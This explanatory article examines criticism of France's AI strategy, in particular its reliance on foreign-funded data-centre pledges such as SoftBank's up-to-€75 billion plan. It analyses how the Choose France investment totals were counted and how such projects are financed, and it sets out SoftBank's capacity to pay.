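# Criticism of France's reliance on foreign-funded data-centre pledges for its AI strategy

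## What is France's AI plan, and what do its critics say?

France wants to become the main place in Europe where companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI). This requires data centres, buildings full of computers with their own power supply and cooling, and France is relying largely on foreign investors to pay for them. The biggest pledge, of up to €75 billion, comes from SoftBank, a Japanese technology investment group. President Emmanuel Macron celebrated it in Paris on 1 June 2026. Two weeks later he hosted the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, at Evian in the French Alps, with AI near the top of the agenda. Critics object that companies often build much less than they announce. They also argue that foreign control of computing capacity is hard to reconcile with digital sovereignty, roughly the ability of a state, or of Europe, to control the digital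 systems it depends on.

### The June criticism

The criticism's catchphrase, "built on other people's billions", comes from the rest of the headline of *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (2026), published by the technology news site The Next Web on 15 June 2026, the day the G7 opened. The site credited the idea to Bloomberg, whose report by Ania Nussbaum, Benoit Berthelot and Mark Bergen came out the same day. Energy Connects, a trade publication, also ran the Bloomberg report as *Macron’s G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers* (2026). The two articles differ a good deal, though they are easy to mistake for one argument.

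The Next Web mainly questioned whether the promised data centres would be built. It described SoftBank's pledge and the others as "commitments and plans, multi-year and conditional", and warned that a slow grid connection, a planning problem or a shift in the economics of AI could delay or shrink any of them. It named no French pledge that had failed, but Bloomberg named two. Fluidstack, a cloud-computing startup, promised €10 billion in 2025 for a supercomputing site in France and then abandoned the project, and an investment by the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries did not go ahead despite substantial public subsidies. Bloomberg added that it is unclear whether SoftBank can raise the money for its many AI commitments, and that the 2027 presidential election, in which French law bars Macron from standing, makes the politics uncertain. Bloomberg's examples are stronger grounds for doubting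 the pledges than The Next Web's general warning, though two failures are too few to show how often such pledges fail.

Only Bloomberg raised sovereignty. It pointed out that Macron has argued for years that Europe must not become a "vassal" of the United States, yet the new data centres will probably rely on American chips and cloud services, and French intelligence was using software from Palantir, an American data-analysis company. The government has since said it will replace Palantir with software from the French firm ChapsVision, according to the Paris-based journalist Harrison Stetler (2026). The Next Web made a narrower complaint about other people's money, which was that Macron does not control it. It did not discuss what foreign owners might do with the finished data centres.

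The Next Web did credit Macron on electricity. France makes most of its power in nuclear reactors, so it has plenty of low-carbon supply at a time when grid capacity limits the industry more than anything else, and that advantage does not depend on any foreign investor. The Next Web also acknowledged that Macron can bring industry leaders together. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, came to Evian at his invitation, and Fortune (2026) counted 11 AI chief executives at the summit. It is less clear how much France gains from that access. Agathe Demarais of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Fortune that the United States and China lead in AI, "with not much space for other G7 economies to play a driving role".

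### Data centres, gigawatts and Choose France

An AI data centre holds specialised chips that run the calculations for training models and answering users. The chips use a lot of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, so cooling them requires additional power. The industry therefore measures a site's size by the electric power it can draw. One gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts. SoftBank aims to build 5 GW in France, and the first phase of 3.1 GW has named sites in the northern region of Hauts-de-France. Bloomberg estimated that those sites alone would need nearly twice the output of the country's most modern nuclear plant.

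Power is a better measure of the pledges than money, because the euro figures do not seem to cover the same things. According to Reuters' *Factbox-Major investment pledges at Choose France summit*, Nebius, a Dutch AI cloud company, plans to spend more than €8 billion on a 240-megawatt site, or about €33 billion per gigawatt. The data-centre company Verne and the French investment firm Ardian plan to spend up to €5 billion on 500 megawatts, or €10 billion per gigawatt. Presumably Nebius's figure includes chips, while Verne and Ardian's covers little beyond buildings and electrical equipment.

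"Foreign" can also mean several things, because the developer that builds a data centre, the operator that runs it and the tenant that rents its computing capacity may come from three different countries. The biggest users of such space include the hyperscalers, which are very large cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Stetler writes that American hyperscalers control about 70% of the European market.

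Macron announces many of the pledges at Choose France, an annual summit he launched in 2018 to attract foreign companies. More than 200 business leaders from some 50 countries attended the ninth edition, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Choose France 2026* (2026). Before the 2025 edition, the ministry counted 178 announcements worth €46.9 billion since the first summit. A year later, Rose and Bridge (2026) reported for Reuters that the total had reached 231 projects and €87 billion, and on 1 June 2026 Macron announced another 71 projects worth €93 billion. Macron (2026), in *Déclaration du Président de la République en présence de Masayoshi Son*, described the earlier €87 billion as "confirmed, delivered". Rose and Bridge called the same sum pledges, and much of the doubt about the plan is over whether the money has been delivered or only pledged.

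The AI plan took its present shape at the AI Action Summit in Paris, where on 10 February 2025 Macron announced €109 billion of French and foreign private investment. Some of those investors have since expanded their plans. Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager, raised its pledge from €20 billion to €30 billion, and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX is about to choose a second site with Bpifrance, the French public investment bank.

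SoftBank came in later. Macron met its founder, Masayoshi Son, in Tokyo in early April 2026 and, according to Son, asked him, "Masa, are you quick?" SoftBank Group (2026) announced the plan on 30 May, just in time for Choose France. Macron is proud that it took only two months, but the speed is also a reason to wonder how much of the €45 billion first phase anyone had worked out by then.

Shortly before the G7 met at Evian, sovereignty became a pressing concern because the US government blocked foreign nationals from using the most advanced models of Anthropic, an American AI company. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that Macron led talks at the summit on how to deploy such models through "trusted partners". He also promised more funding for France's own AI industry as a kind of insurance, Newsday (2026) reported. More data centres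 on French soil would not have restored access to Anthropic's models, though they might help a European company train a replacement.

### Macron's case

Macron's case starts with electricity. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, Macron (2025) told investors that nuclear reactors produce more than 75% of France's power, that this power is low-carbon, that operators can adjust its output to demand, and that France had exported 90 terawatt-hours the year before. He contrasted an American friend's slogan, "drill, baby, drill", with France's "plug, baby, plug". Spread evenly over a year, 90 terawatt-hours is about 10 GW, twice what SoftBank wants for its whole plan. The surplus is therefore large enough on paper, though the grid at a given site may not be able to deliver it.

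The government had also identified 35 data-centre sites by February 2025, and Macron promised to speed up permits with the "Notre-Dame" method, named after the rapid rebuilding of the Paris cathedral, which means making a decision, cutting procedures and putting someone in charge. Britain's experience suggests that he is right to care about such things. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI paused its UK data-centre project in April 2026, citing energy costs and regulation.

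Macron says the projects would close Europe's gap in computing capacity with the United States and China. *President Emmanuel Macron announces €93 billion in 'Choose France' investments* (Blackburn, 2026) quotes him, in English, as saying they would make France "by far the leading country hosting data centres" in Europe. He also says they would bring factories, since SoftBank and the French electrical-equipment maker Schneider Electric plan to make data-centre components at Dunkirk. Son argues that France, which already exports electricity, could use it to produce something more valuable and "export intelligence".

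Roland Lescure, the minister for the economy and digital sovereignty, said in SoftBank's press release that the investment "contributes to our goal of digital sovereignty". He mentioned jobs, stronger infrastructure and SoftBank's French partners, but did not say who would use the computers, which is what the critics want to know.

Macron answered the doubts about delivery more forcefully, saying on 1 June that the first three gigawatts were "sure and firm" and that he announced things only once they were certain. AFP (2026) reported that he told foreign executives at Versailles the same day that everything they had signed would be "executed and delivered on time", and staked his "credibility" on it. SoftBank's own date for the first phase is 2031, so he will have left office long before anyone can hold him to this.

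Within three weeks, The Next Web presented the same pledges as a triumph. *Macron and Modi are winning the AI infrastructure race*, published on 4 July 2026, credits the French president and Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, with recognising that the people who control capital respond to heads of state, not policy papers. Macron and Son exchanged text messages while negotiating. Modi met Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, in New Delhi in late June, and Jassy announced $48 billion of investment in India through 2030.

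This is good evidence that personal diplomacy produces announcements, but it is weaker as a comparison of the two countries. SoftBank's figure is a maximum for data centres alone, whereas only $21 billion of Amazon's $48 billion will go to AI and cloud infrastructure. The largest Indian sum in the piece, $110 billion over seven years, comes from Reliance Industries, an Indian company. Anyone worried about foreign ownership might find that contrast with France more interesting, but The Next Web does not discuss it.

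The Next Web raised the same doubt under the heading "The pledge problem", recalling that £31 billion of technology investment pledged to the UK had largely failed to materialise. It argued that France was different because construction was already under way at identified sites, but it did not say which ones. That claim goes further than Macron's statement a month earlier that work at SoftBank's sites would begin in the coming months.

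### The two objections

Critics can doubt that the pledges will be delivered without doubting SoftBank's or Macron's sincerity, because a sincere company can still fail to borrow the money, get the grid connection or find a tenant. The record total at Versailles is also a poor guide to the wider economy. The economist Sylvain Bersinger told reporters that corporate investment in France as a whole was depressed and that reindustrialisation remained "more of a pious wish than a reality". He also expects many of Macron's likely successors to disown his legacy, which matters for projects that need years of cooperation from the state. By December 2026 the succession was already affecting coverage of AI policy, as in Euronews' *France's AI crossroads* (2026), while Macron was still pressing for more money, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026).

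The sovereignty objection would apply even if SoftBank built every megawatt on time. On the day of the Versailles summit, Blackman (2026) asked in *AI landlord* whether Europe was gaining control of AI infrastructure "or simply hosting it". Stetler made the case at greater length in August, citing a French parliamentary report of July 2026 that found only 1.4 GW of 15 GW of projected capacity to be of European origin. He also quoted Lou Welgryn, president of the Paris campaign group Data for Good, who fears that a rush to build will deepen dependence on the companies that already dominate the core of the technology. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank, is less hostile and sees a case for more sovereign computing capacity in Europe, but wants governments to decide what it is for before rushing to build it.

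The critics' two objections are in tension. Blackman remarked in June that SoftBank's plan included no American hyperscalers, which might seem good for sovereignty. By August, Stetler was reporting that Son had spoken of working closely with an unnamed hyperscaler. If that company signs a long lease, lenders will have a much better reason to finance the buildings, but the French government will find it harder to explain how they are sovereign.

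## What did the investors promise, and what does "up to" mean?

An "up to" figure is the most a company says it may invest, and the company can spend far less without breaking its word. SoftBank's €75 billion is an "up to" figure, as are several of the smaller sums behind the totals Macron announces, so it is worth checking how much of the money already has a site and a date.

### SoftBank's wording

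SoftBank Group headed its release of 30 May 2026 with the statement that it was "to Build 5 GW" of data-centre capacity in France. In the text, it announced a "commitment" to develop and operate that capacity, "representing an investment of up to €75 billion". SoftBank therefore committed to the capacity but gave only a maximum figure for the investment.

Further down, the wording gets weaker. For the first phase, SoftBank wrote of "plans to deliver" 3.1 GW by 2031, with an initial €45 billion, at Dunkirk (in the neighbouring port town of Loon-Plage), Bosquel and Bouchain. For the remaining 1.9 GW and up to €30 billion, it wrote only that it "also plans to develop additional sites across France", without naming places or setting a date. It mentioned no signed lease, loan or power contract for any part of the 5 GW.

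SoftBank's release ends with a notice that forward-looking statements carry risks and that results may "differ materially" from them. The notice confirms that the release is a statement of plans, not a contract with the French state. It isn't a sign that SoftBank has private doubts, because listed companies attach such notices to almost everything they publish.

Even the three named sites were at different stages. On the same day, SoftBank Group (2026) announced that its majority-owned joint venture with Sesterce, a French AI infrastructure company, had won the right to develop 1 GW at Bosquel after the local councils called for projects. At Bouchain, the state-owned electricity company EDF has chosen SoftBank as preferred bidder for a 400 MW data centre on the site of an old power station, according to webhosting.today (2026). A preferred bidder normally still has to sign a contract.

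By subtraction, Dunkirk has to supply about 1.7 GW, more than half of the first phase. In SoftBank's release, the head of the port and the mayor welcomed the project but also mentioned an ongoing competitive tender for a data centre in the port's Western Harbour. SoftBank did not say whether its site depends on that tender. If it does, the largest part of the "sure and firm" gigawatts was still open to competition when Macron vouched for them.

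Macron was more careful about the €75 billion than the Élysée's French transcript suggests. Speaking English, he referred to "the 75 billion you mentioned and expressed", according to the machine transcript published as *President Macron and SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son Deliver Joint Statement in Paris* (2026). The Élysée's version rendered this as the €75 billion "que vous avez débloqués", meaning "that you have released", as though the money were already available. When Macron switched to French, he described only the €45 billion as confirmed and said the rest could arrive "in the years to come". He also gave a tight schedule for the first phase, with the sites finished between the end of 2029 and the middle of 2030 and in full production by the end of 2030. This is compatible with SoftBank's "by 2031" only if SoftBank meant the very start of 2031.

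Some reports described the last €30 billion as conditional on the first phase. According to ActuIA's *SoftBank in France*, SoftBank must deploy the whole 3.1 GW before it triggers the next tranche, and webhosting.today cited unnamed analysts who considered the €30 billion aspirational. SoftBank stated no such condition in its release, and Son said the company was already evaluating sites for another 3 GW, more than it needs to reach 5 GW. The analysts' view is still a sensible prediction, since a company that struggles to build at Bosquel is unlikely to start somewhere else.

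Son's account of the negotiations also suggests that the 5 GW began as a target rather than a total of actual projects. He first told Macron that he could "try for 2 gigawatts", and later offered by text message to aim for five. SoftBank spent the following weeks looking for sites.

### What €75 billion would pay for

Synergy Research, cited by ActuIA, estimates that France had about 1.6 GW of AI data-centre capacity at the end of 2024. SoftBank's pledge alone would add three times that. The first phase would cost about €14.5 billion per gigawatt, and the rest up to €15.8 billion per gigawatt. That is too much for the buildings alone, judging by other French projects, and too little for buildings full of AI chips.

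| Project | Sum | Capacity | Per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookfield's subsidiary Data4, Escaudain | €5 billion | 0.7 GW | €7 billion |
| Phoenix Group, several French sites | up to €4 billion | about 0.5 GW | €8 billion |
| Brookfield, Cambrai | over €10 billion | up to 1 GW | €10 billion |
| Verne and Ardian, Paris region | up to €5 billion | 0.5 GW | €10 billion |
| SoftBank, first phase | €45 billion | 3.1 GW | €14.5 billion |
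| SoftBank, the rest | up to €30 billion | 1.9 GW | €15.8 billion |
| Nebius, Béthune | over €8 billion | 0.24 GW | €33 billion |
| Emirati campus, as first announced | €50 billion | 1 GW | €50 billion |

The figures for Escaudain come from Telecompaper's *Data4 confirms EUR 5 bln data centre project in Hauts-de-France*, and most of the others come from the government's press kits for the Choose France summits. The comparison is rough because some companies may quote the power they can draw from the grid and others the power that reaches the computers, and none has published a breakdown of costs. The Emirati price is especially uncertain because the partners later gave the same €50 billion maximum for a 1.4 GW campus, which would make the price €36 billion per gigawatt.

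Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave a more direct estimate in August 2025, when he told analysts that a gigawatt of AI data centre cost $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion went to Nvidia. At the exchange rate of June 2026, that is a total of €43 billion to €51 billion, with roughly €30 billion for Nvidia's equipment and €13 billion to €21 billion for everything else. SoftBank's price is within the range for everything else and is half of what Nvidia's equipment would cost.

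Son said at the Élysée on 1 June that the €75 billion was for "the AI data center", and that the total would be much larger "if you include the chip and system". It is unclear how much larger. The machine transcript has him putting the total at close to $750 billion, as does a second transcript, *Softbank's Son and French President Macron Announce 45 Billion-Euro AI Investment* (2026). That would be $150 billion per gigawatt, two and a half times the top of Huang's range. A total of $250 billion would exactly match the bottom of that range, so Son may have misspoken, or the software may have transcribed him incorrectly.

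By Huang's figures, the chips for 5 GW would cost about €150 billion, twice SoftBank's entire pledge. Somebody else, most likely the tenants, will presumably have to buy them. This makes the pledge more credible, because €75 billion could not fill 5 GW with chips at current prices, but it also means the pledge covers only the cheaper part of the project. Unless tenants spend the other €150 billion, France would have the buildings and the power supply but little AI computing.

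Son said that SoftBank "does not put all of the money" into its own part either, and that it would use project finance because its customers were hyperscalers. In project finance, banks and other investors lend to a company set up for a single project and rely on that project's income for repayment. The €75 billion is therefore the estimated price of the buildings and their equipment, and SoftBank has not said what share will come from its own funds. It also has not disclosed any anchor tenants, prices or terms of access, as TechRepublic's *SoftBank Plans €75B AI Data Center Buildout in France* points out, and lenders will want to know about those first.

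### The €93 billion

SoftBank accounts for 48% of the €93 billion announced at Choose France in 2026 if the government counted only the first phase of SoftBank's pledge, and 81% if it counted the maximum. The government's press kit, Choose France's *9e édition du Sommet* (2026), lists both sums for SoftBank but does not show which one is included in the total.

The listed investments add up to almost exactly €93 billion if SoftBank's is counted as €45 billion, and to about €123 billion if it is counted as €75 billion. Macron confirmed the lower total on the day, saying that SoftBank made up "nearly half" of it and that he had left out the investments still to come. The government deserves some credit for this, because it could have claimed a record €123 billion and few reporters would have objected.

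It was less strict with the other data-centre projects. The total adds up only if it includes €4 billion from Phoenix Group, an Emirati company, which the government itself described as "potential" investment. Phoenix's first phase is an 18-megawatt campus near Lyon, costing a little over €100 million. The total also includes the maximum of €5 billion from Verne and Ardian, although they expect only half of the capacity by 2030, and €7.5 billion from MGX and Bpifrance for a site they had not yet chosen.

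The total includes only €10 billion for Brookfield, the amount by which it raised its earlier pledge, which avoids counting the same money twice. Brookfield's new maximum of €30 billion is hard to reconcile with the published costs of the two sites it will fund, according to the press kit, at Cambrai and Escaudain. Brookfield had earlier put the cost of Cambrai at more than €10 billion, and Data4 puts Escaudain at €5 billion. The remaining €15 billion or so might be for chips, or Cambrai may have become much more expensive, but Brookfield has not said.

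Macron nevertheless called the whole €93 billion "confirmed". He counted only the first phase of SoftBank's pledge, and doing the same for Phoenix and Verne would have lowered the total by about €6 billion. That difference is small. The word "confirmed" is a bigger problem, because it suggests that a site nobody has selected is as certain as one with a signed contract.

The six data-centre pledges come to about €79.5 billion, or 85% of the total. The other 65 announcements total about €13 billion, an average of €200 million each. A few of these are investments only in a loose sense. Octopus, a British energy company, may spend up to €150 million on a heat-pump factory once demand for heat pumps is high enough, and a Saudi foundation will spend about €250 million on holding an e-sports tournament in Paris. Without AI, the 2026 summit's total would have been well below the previous year's €40.8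 billion.

The data-centre money was also overwhelmingly foreign, as one would expect at an event for foreign investors. SoftBank provides 57% of it. At least three of the six projects have French partners: Sesterce holds a minority of SoftBank's venture at Bosquel, Bpifrance is working with MGX, and Ardian with Verne. The government's list does not show how much of the cost these partners will bear. None of the six lead investors is American. The American companies on the list mostly promised offices, training, warehouses or research.

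### How "up to" got lost

Several news reports turned SoftBank's ceiling into a plain forecast. The headline of Katanich's *Creating thousands of high-skilled jobs* (2026) included "SoftBank to invest €75bn". BSS's *SoftBank to spend $87.5 billion on AI centres in France* (2026), which the Bangladeshi agency republished from the French news agency AFP, said the company would spend "some 75 billion euros". AFP was summarising an interview in which Son told the newspaper La Tribune Dimanche that the investment would be "75 billion euros in total", so the reporters were not careless. SoftBank's lawyers presumably chose the wording of the release, but not of Son's interview.

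Other outlets kept the distinction. Berthelot (2026) included "up to" in the headline, *SoftBank plans up to €75 billion investment in French AI centers*, and Agence Europe (2026) wrote of an "intention". According to GDN Online's version of the Reuters report, SoftBank will spend €45 billion, and this "could potentially rise" to €75 billion. That is probably the fairest short description of the pledge, though "will" still sounds a little too firm, because nobody has yet announced financing for the first phase.

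Some reports that dropped "up to" also made other mistakes. Chang (2026), in *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*, assigned the full €75 billion to the three northern sites, which are supposed to cost €45 billion. Chang's total of more than €110 billion roughly matches the official list's total for data centres and other AI projects if SoftBank's pledge is counted at its maximum. Capacity's *SoftBank AI campus drives record €93bn investment haul at Choose France summit* (2026) gave the right figure for the first phase but called it "more than half" of the summit total, when it is slightly less than half.

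The Next Web introduced its June criticism by writing that Macron had the backing of SoftBank's plan of up to €75 billion "and a €93bn Choose France haul". Both figures are correct, but the second includes the €45 billion first phase of SoftBank's plan, so adding them to get €168 billion counts that phase twice. The correct total is €123 billion. At least €37.5 billion of that had no chosen site in June: SoftBank's last €30 billion and the €7.5 billion for MGX and Bpifrance's second campus.

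### The €109 billion of February 2025

The earlier total of €109 billion, from the AI Action Summit, was less firm. Choose France's *8e édition du Sommet* (2025), the government's press kit for the Choose France summit that followed, described it as "intentions d'investissement", or investment intentions, by private companies over the coming years. Macron compared the plan to Stargate, the $500 billion American data-centre project that SoftBank and MGX both back, and said the ratio was the same.

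Most of the sums below come from *Details of 110 billion euros in investment pledges at France's AI summit* (Stargardter, 2025). The Emirati range and Bpifrance's share come from SiliconANGLE (2025).

| Investor | Country | Pledge |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, starting with MGX | UAE | €30–50 billion |
| Brookfield | Canada | €20 billion |
| Bpifrance | France (public) | €10 billion |
| Fluidstack | United Kingdom | €10 billion for an initial phase |
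| Amazon | United States | €6 billion by 2031 |
| Digital Realty | United States | up to €6 billion |
| Apollo | United States | $5 billion (about €4.8 billion) for AI-related energy |
| Iliad | France | over €3 billion |
| Equinix | United States | €0.6 billion |

These pledges come to about €110 billion if the Emirates invest €50 billion, and about €90 billion if they invest €30 billion. Stargardter listed only some of the investors, so the close match between €110 billion and the official total could be partly luck. But Business France, the government's investment agency, also used the higher number for the Emirates. Its *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* says they are "to build a €50 billion one-gigawatt AI campus" and gives no range. The government apparently included the Emirates' uncertain €20 billion in its 2025 total, although it left SoftBank's uncertain €30 billion out of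 the 2026 total.

So the two headline totals are not comparable, even though both describe private plans for AI. The Emirati pledge also became vaguer once it was linked to a specific project. By May 2025 the €50 billion was the ceiling of a framework agreement between France and the UAE, and the first part of the campus, at Fouju near Paris, accounted for €8.5 billion of it. The second site would bring this to €16 billion, about a third of the ceiling, and Bpifrance and the other partners may be paying for part of the €16 billion.

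About 46% of the €109 billion was Emirati, 18% Canadian, 16% American and 9% British. The identifiable French share was around 12%, nearly all of it from Bpifrance and Iliad, a telecoms company. The French AI developer Mistral also promised a large computing cluster, but Stargardter's list gives no price for it. Even if Mistral contributed several billion euros, foreigners would still provide more than four-fifths of the money.

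Not all of the pledged investment was new. Amazon had already pledged €1.2 billion of its €6 billion in May 2024, and Business France described Iliad's €3 billion as an increase on an existing plan. Fluidstack's €10 billion was based on a memorandum of understanding, which is usually non-binding, and Fluidstack's later withdrawal removed 9% of the total.

### Public money

The phrase "other people's billions" is accurate as far as the state budget goes. Bpifrance's €10 billion, about 9% of the 2025 total, is an investment on which it expects a return, not a subsidy. In the 2026 total, public money for the data centres is unlikely to exceed whatever share of the €7.5 billion second campus Bpifrance takes on. According to the 2026 Choose France press kit, the state has also spent more than €2.5 billion on AI research, development and innovation under France 2030, its €54 billion investment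 plan for a range of advanced industries. Neither total includes that money.

The state does not fund more mainly because it cannot easily afford to. Paying for SoftBank's first phase alone would take more than four-fifths of the France 2030 budget, which also has to cover quantum computing, space and cybersecurity. Another programme of the same size is very unlikely because the European Union opened an excessive-deficit procedure against France in July 2024.

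Subsidies would also be an expensive way to get these projects built. According to a mid-term review of France 2030 that the government published on info.gouv.fr in July 2026, each public euro had drawn in €1.30 of private money. At that rate, the state would have to spend about €40 billion to produce €93 billion of investment. The cost would probably be lower, because the ratio comes from grants for research and new factories, which are riskier than data centres with a good tenant, but it would still be very large next to what the government is spending now.

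Instead, the government offers investors help that costs it less cash. It identifies suitable land, asks RTE, the high-voltage grid operator, to reserve power for selected sites, and speeds up permits. It has also cut taxes for all companies, lowering corporation tax from 33% to 25% and taxes on production by €10 billion a year. The government would have borne most of the cost of these measures whether or not SoftBank came.

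A reasonable argument for this approach is that if a foreign data centre stands empty, its lenders and owners lose their money, while the French taxpayer loses little. The Next Web wrote that SoftBank's commitment supported sovereign AI "at a scale that no European government initiative has matched". But because the government pays for very little, it has little to withhold from investors who don't deliver. It can refuse a permit or give reserved power to another company, but it has no subsidy to claw back if a company announces 5 GW and builds 1 GW.

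### Why the yearly totals do not add up

The €87 billion from Choose France summits up to 2025, the €109 billion from the AI summit and the €93 billion from 2026 add up to €289 billion, but this total counts some pledges twice. The government acknowledged in the 2025 Choose France press kit that €20.8 billion of that year's €40.8 billion came from three pledges already made at the AI summit. These must be Brookfield's €10 billion for Cambrai, MGX's €8.5 billion for Fouju and Digital Realty's €2.3 billion for Marseille and the Paris region, since they add up to exactly €20.8 billion. Only about half of the 2025 record was new, and without the overlap the total for all the summits falls to about €268 billion.

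The 2026 figures probably contain more duplication. MGX's second campus looks like part of the Emirati framework of up to €50 billion, and if so, the government had already counted its €7.5 billion in February 2025. The government did not present this campus as a repeat, although it had done so with the first.

The pledges also cover different periods. Nebius wants its site at Béthune running at full capacity in 2027, and SoftBank's first phase runs to 2031. Prologis, an American warehouse company, announced four data centres near Paris in 2025 and expects to finish them by 2035. A yearly Choose France total therefore shows how much companies announced that year. It cannot be compared with annual investment in the national accounts, and a record in June 2026 does not mean that companies spent more in France that year.

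The government also does not seem to subtract pledges that fail. The 2025 Choose France press kit's map of projects announced since 2018 includes one by the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries and its partner STMicroelectronics. GlobalFoundries' investment did not go ahead, and the 2026 map omits the project, but both press kits give the same amounts for every year from 2018 to 2024.

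## Can SoftBank pay for it?

SoftBank can probably afford its own share of the first phase, because in such a deal the sponsor pays only a fraction of the €45 billion. The rest has to come from lenders, who will want to see tenants first, and SoftBank has not named any. SoftBank's own share is also less secure than its wealth suggests, because most of that wealth is in OpenAI and Arm, the British chip designer it controls. If tenants and lenders lost interest in AI, SoftBank would be short of money at the same time.

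### How a data centre gets its money

In project finance, the sponsor of a large data centre usually puts up less than half the cost and borrows the rest through the project company. The loans are often non-recourse, which means that if the project fails, the lenders can seize the site but can't make the sponsor repay any remaining debt. Lenders accept this because a tenant has signed a long lease, often for ten or fifteen years, and must pay the rent whether or not it needs the computing capacity. If the tenant is Microsoft, the lenders are relying on Microsoft's credit rather than the developer's. An anchor tenant is one that commits to a large part of a site in advance.

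If SoftBank put in 20% of the first phase's cost, or €9 billion, and borrowed the other €36 billion at 6% over 15 years, it would repay about €3.7 billion a year. SoftBank has not published its terms, so these numbers are only an illustration. Lenders also want income to exceed repayments by some margin. If they asked for 30%, rent after running costs would have to be about €4.8 billion a year. If tenants signed up for only half the space, lenders might lend only half as much, and SoftBank would have to find €27 billion itself or build less.

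The nearest thing to an anchor tenant in France is Son's unnamed hyperscaler, but working closely with a company does not amount to having a lease with it. Pires (2026), in *SoftBank avança com investimento de 75 mil milhões de euros em IA*, reported in July that SoftBank was going ahead with the 5 GW. On 10 November, SoftBank obtained fast-track status for a 1.3 GW project in France, according to *软银在法国获得1.3吉瓦数据中心项目的快速通道地位* (2026), a newsflash on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. Fast-track status may reassure lenders about delays, but it doesn't provide any funding.

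SoftBank Group's *Q1 FY2026 Earnings Results* (2026), a briefing for investors on 6 August, lists three "key upcoming investments": $10 billion for OpenAI, $5.4 billion for the robotics business of the Swiss engineering company ABB, and $3.1 billion for DigitalBridge, an American firm that manages investments in data centres. France is not on the list, which suggests that SoftBank didn't expect to make a large payment there soon. This evidence is limited, because the list also leaves out SoftBank's American data centres, on which it was already spending heavily.

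The same briefing shows that SoftBank's subsidiary Energy Global has had to give tenants in the United States warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, to get them to sign data-centre leases. By the end of June SoftBank valued this obligation at ¥1.05 trillion, or about $6.5 billion. The figure has grown because Energy Global has become more valuable, and it isn't a cash cost, but tenants who can ask for a stake in the developer are clearly in a strong position. Son may have to make similar concessions in France.

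### What SoftBank owns and owes

SoftBank is mainly an investment company, and it measures its finances by net asset value, which is the value of its holdings minus its net debt, and loan-to-value, which is its net debt as a percentage of the value of those holdings. It aims to keep loan-to-value below 25% in normal times and 35% in a crisis. The September figures below come from 日本時事新聞's *ソフトバンクG、4〜9月期は純損失7680億円 米国の発電設備の見直しで5972億円の損失* (2026), a Japanese news site's summary of the results SoftBank published on 10 November.

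| End of month, 2026 | Net asset value | Loan-to-value | Cash and undrawn credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | ¥40.1 trillion | 17.0% | ¥3.5 trillion |
| June | ¥72.3 trillion | 13.0% | ¥2.3 trillion |
| September | ¥59.8 trillion | 15.9% | ¥5.0 trillion |

At the exchange rate SoftBank used in June, the €45 billion first phase in France would cost about ¥8.3 trillion. SoftBank's cash at the end of September would cover 60% of that, but it paid OpenAI $10 billion, or about ¥1.6 trillion, the next day. That payment alone would lift its loan-to-value ratio to nearly 18%. Adding a €9 billion share of the French sites would raise the ratio to just under 20%, which is within SoftBank's normal limit. Borrowing the whole €45 billion itself would raise it to about 26%, which is above the limit, so SoftBank needs project finance.

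SoftBank's method also lowers the ratio. The company deducts loans secured on particular shares from both its debts and its assets, and counts only half of some of its hybrid debt, which has features of both debt and equity. Without those adjustments, its own figures for June give a ratio of 18.5% instead of 13.0%. Excluding subsidiaries that finance themselves, its total borrowing at that date was ¥18.8 trillion, or about €101 billion. Bonds worth ¥4.4 trillion come due in the four years to June 2030, while SoftBank is supposed to be building in France.

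The rating agencies disagree about how risky this is. In August, S&P rated SoftBank BB+, one step below investment grade, while the Japanese agency JCR rated it A, five steps higher, with a negative outlook. JCR's rating helps SoftBank sell bonds to Japanese savers, but foreign banks considering a loan for Dunkirk are likely to give more weight to S&P's.

Doubts about SoftBank's credit were common when Macron hosted the G7. FW.MEDIA's *Les marchés adorent l'IA, les créanciers beaucoup moins* (2026), published five days before the summit, reported that SoftBank was struggling to raise $6 billion. But in August SoftBank borrowed $10 billion against its OpenAI shares. By mid-September it had also repaid early the $30 billion it had drawn from a bridge loan, a short-term loan used until longer-term funding is in place. The broker XTB argued in August that SoftBank's net asset value and loan-to-value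 ratio did not support talk of tension among lenders.

XTB is right that SoftBank can still borrow, but the two numbers it relied on mostly reflect Arm's share price and are a poor guide to what lenders charge. SoftBank's finance costs more than doubled, from ¥340 billion in the six months to September 2025 to ¥791 billion a year later. Some of the increase was a one-off charge for repaying the bridge loan early, but SoftBank also had much more debt. It replaced most of the bridge loan with other borrowing, including an $11.9 billion term loan and another $5 billion secured on Arm shares.

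SoftBank's November results showed a loss of ¥1.1 trillion for the three months to September, after a profit of ¥2.5 trillion a year earlier, according to *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter* (Kageyama, 2026). Its shares had lost about a third of their value in a year, although they rose nearly 14% on the day of the results, before the release. The loss matters less than it would at a manufacturer, because SoftBank's profits depend heavily on changes in the value of its investments. The $3.7 billion it lost on American power equipment is more relevant to France.

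### The competing American projects

SoftBank had ordered power-generation equipment for its AI data centres in the United States, and had paid $9.5 billion for it by the end of September. It then revised its orders because the requirements of existing and planned projects had changed. According to 日本時事新聞, the loss consisted of about $2.85 billion in advance payments that SoftBank could not get back and $0.88 billion to change and settle contracts. The suppliers granted it discounts of up to $2.1 billion on future purchases over ten years, under certain conditions.

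SoftBank evidently spends billions of dollars on data centres before they open. But it also changed its mind after paying, and was willing to lose more than it would probably have to put into a whole French site. A French mayor might reasonably be cautious when SoftBank describes a plan as firm.

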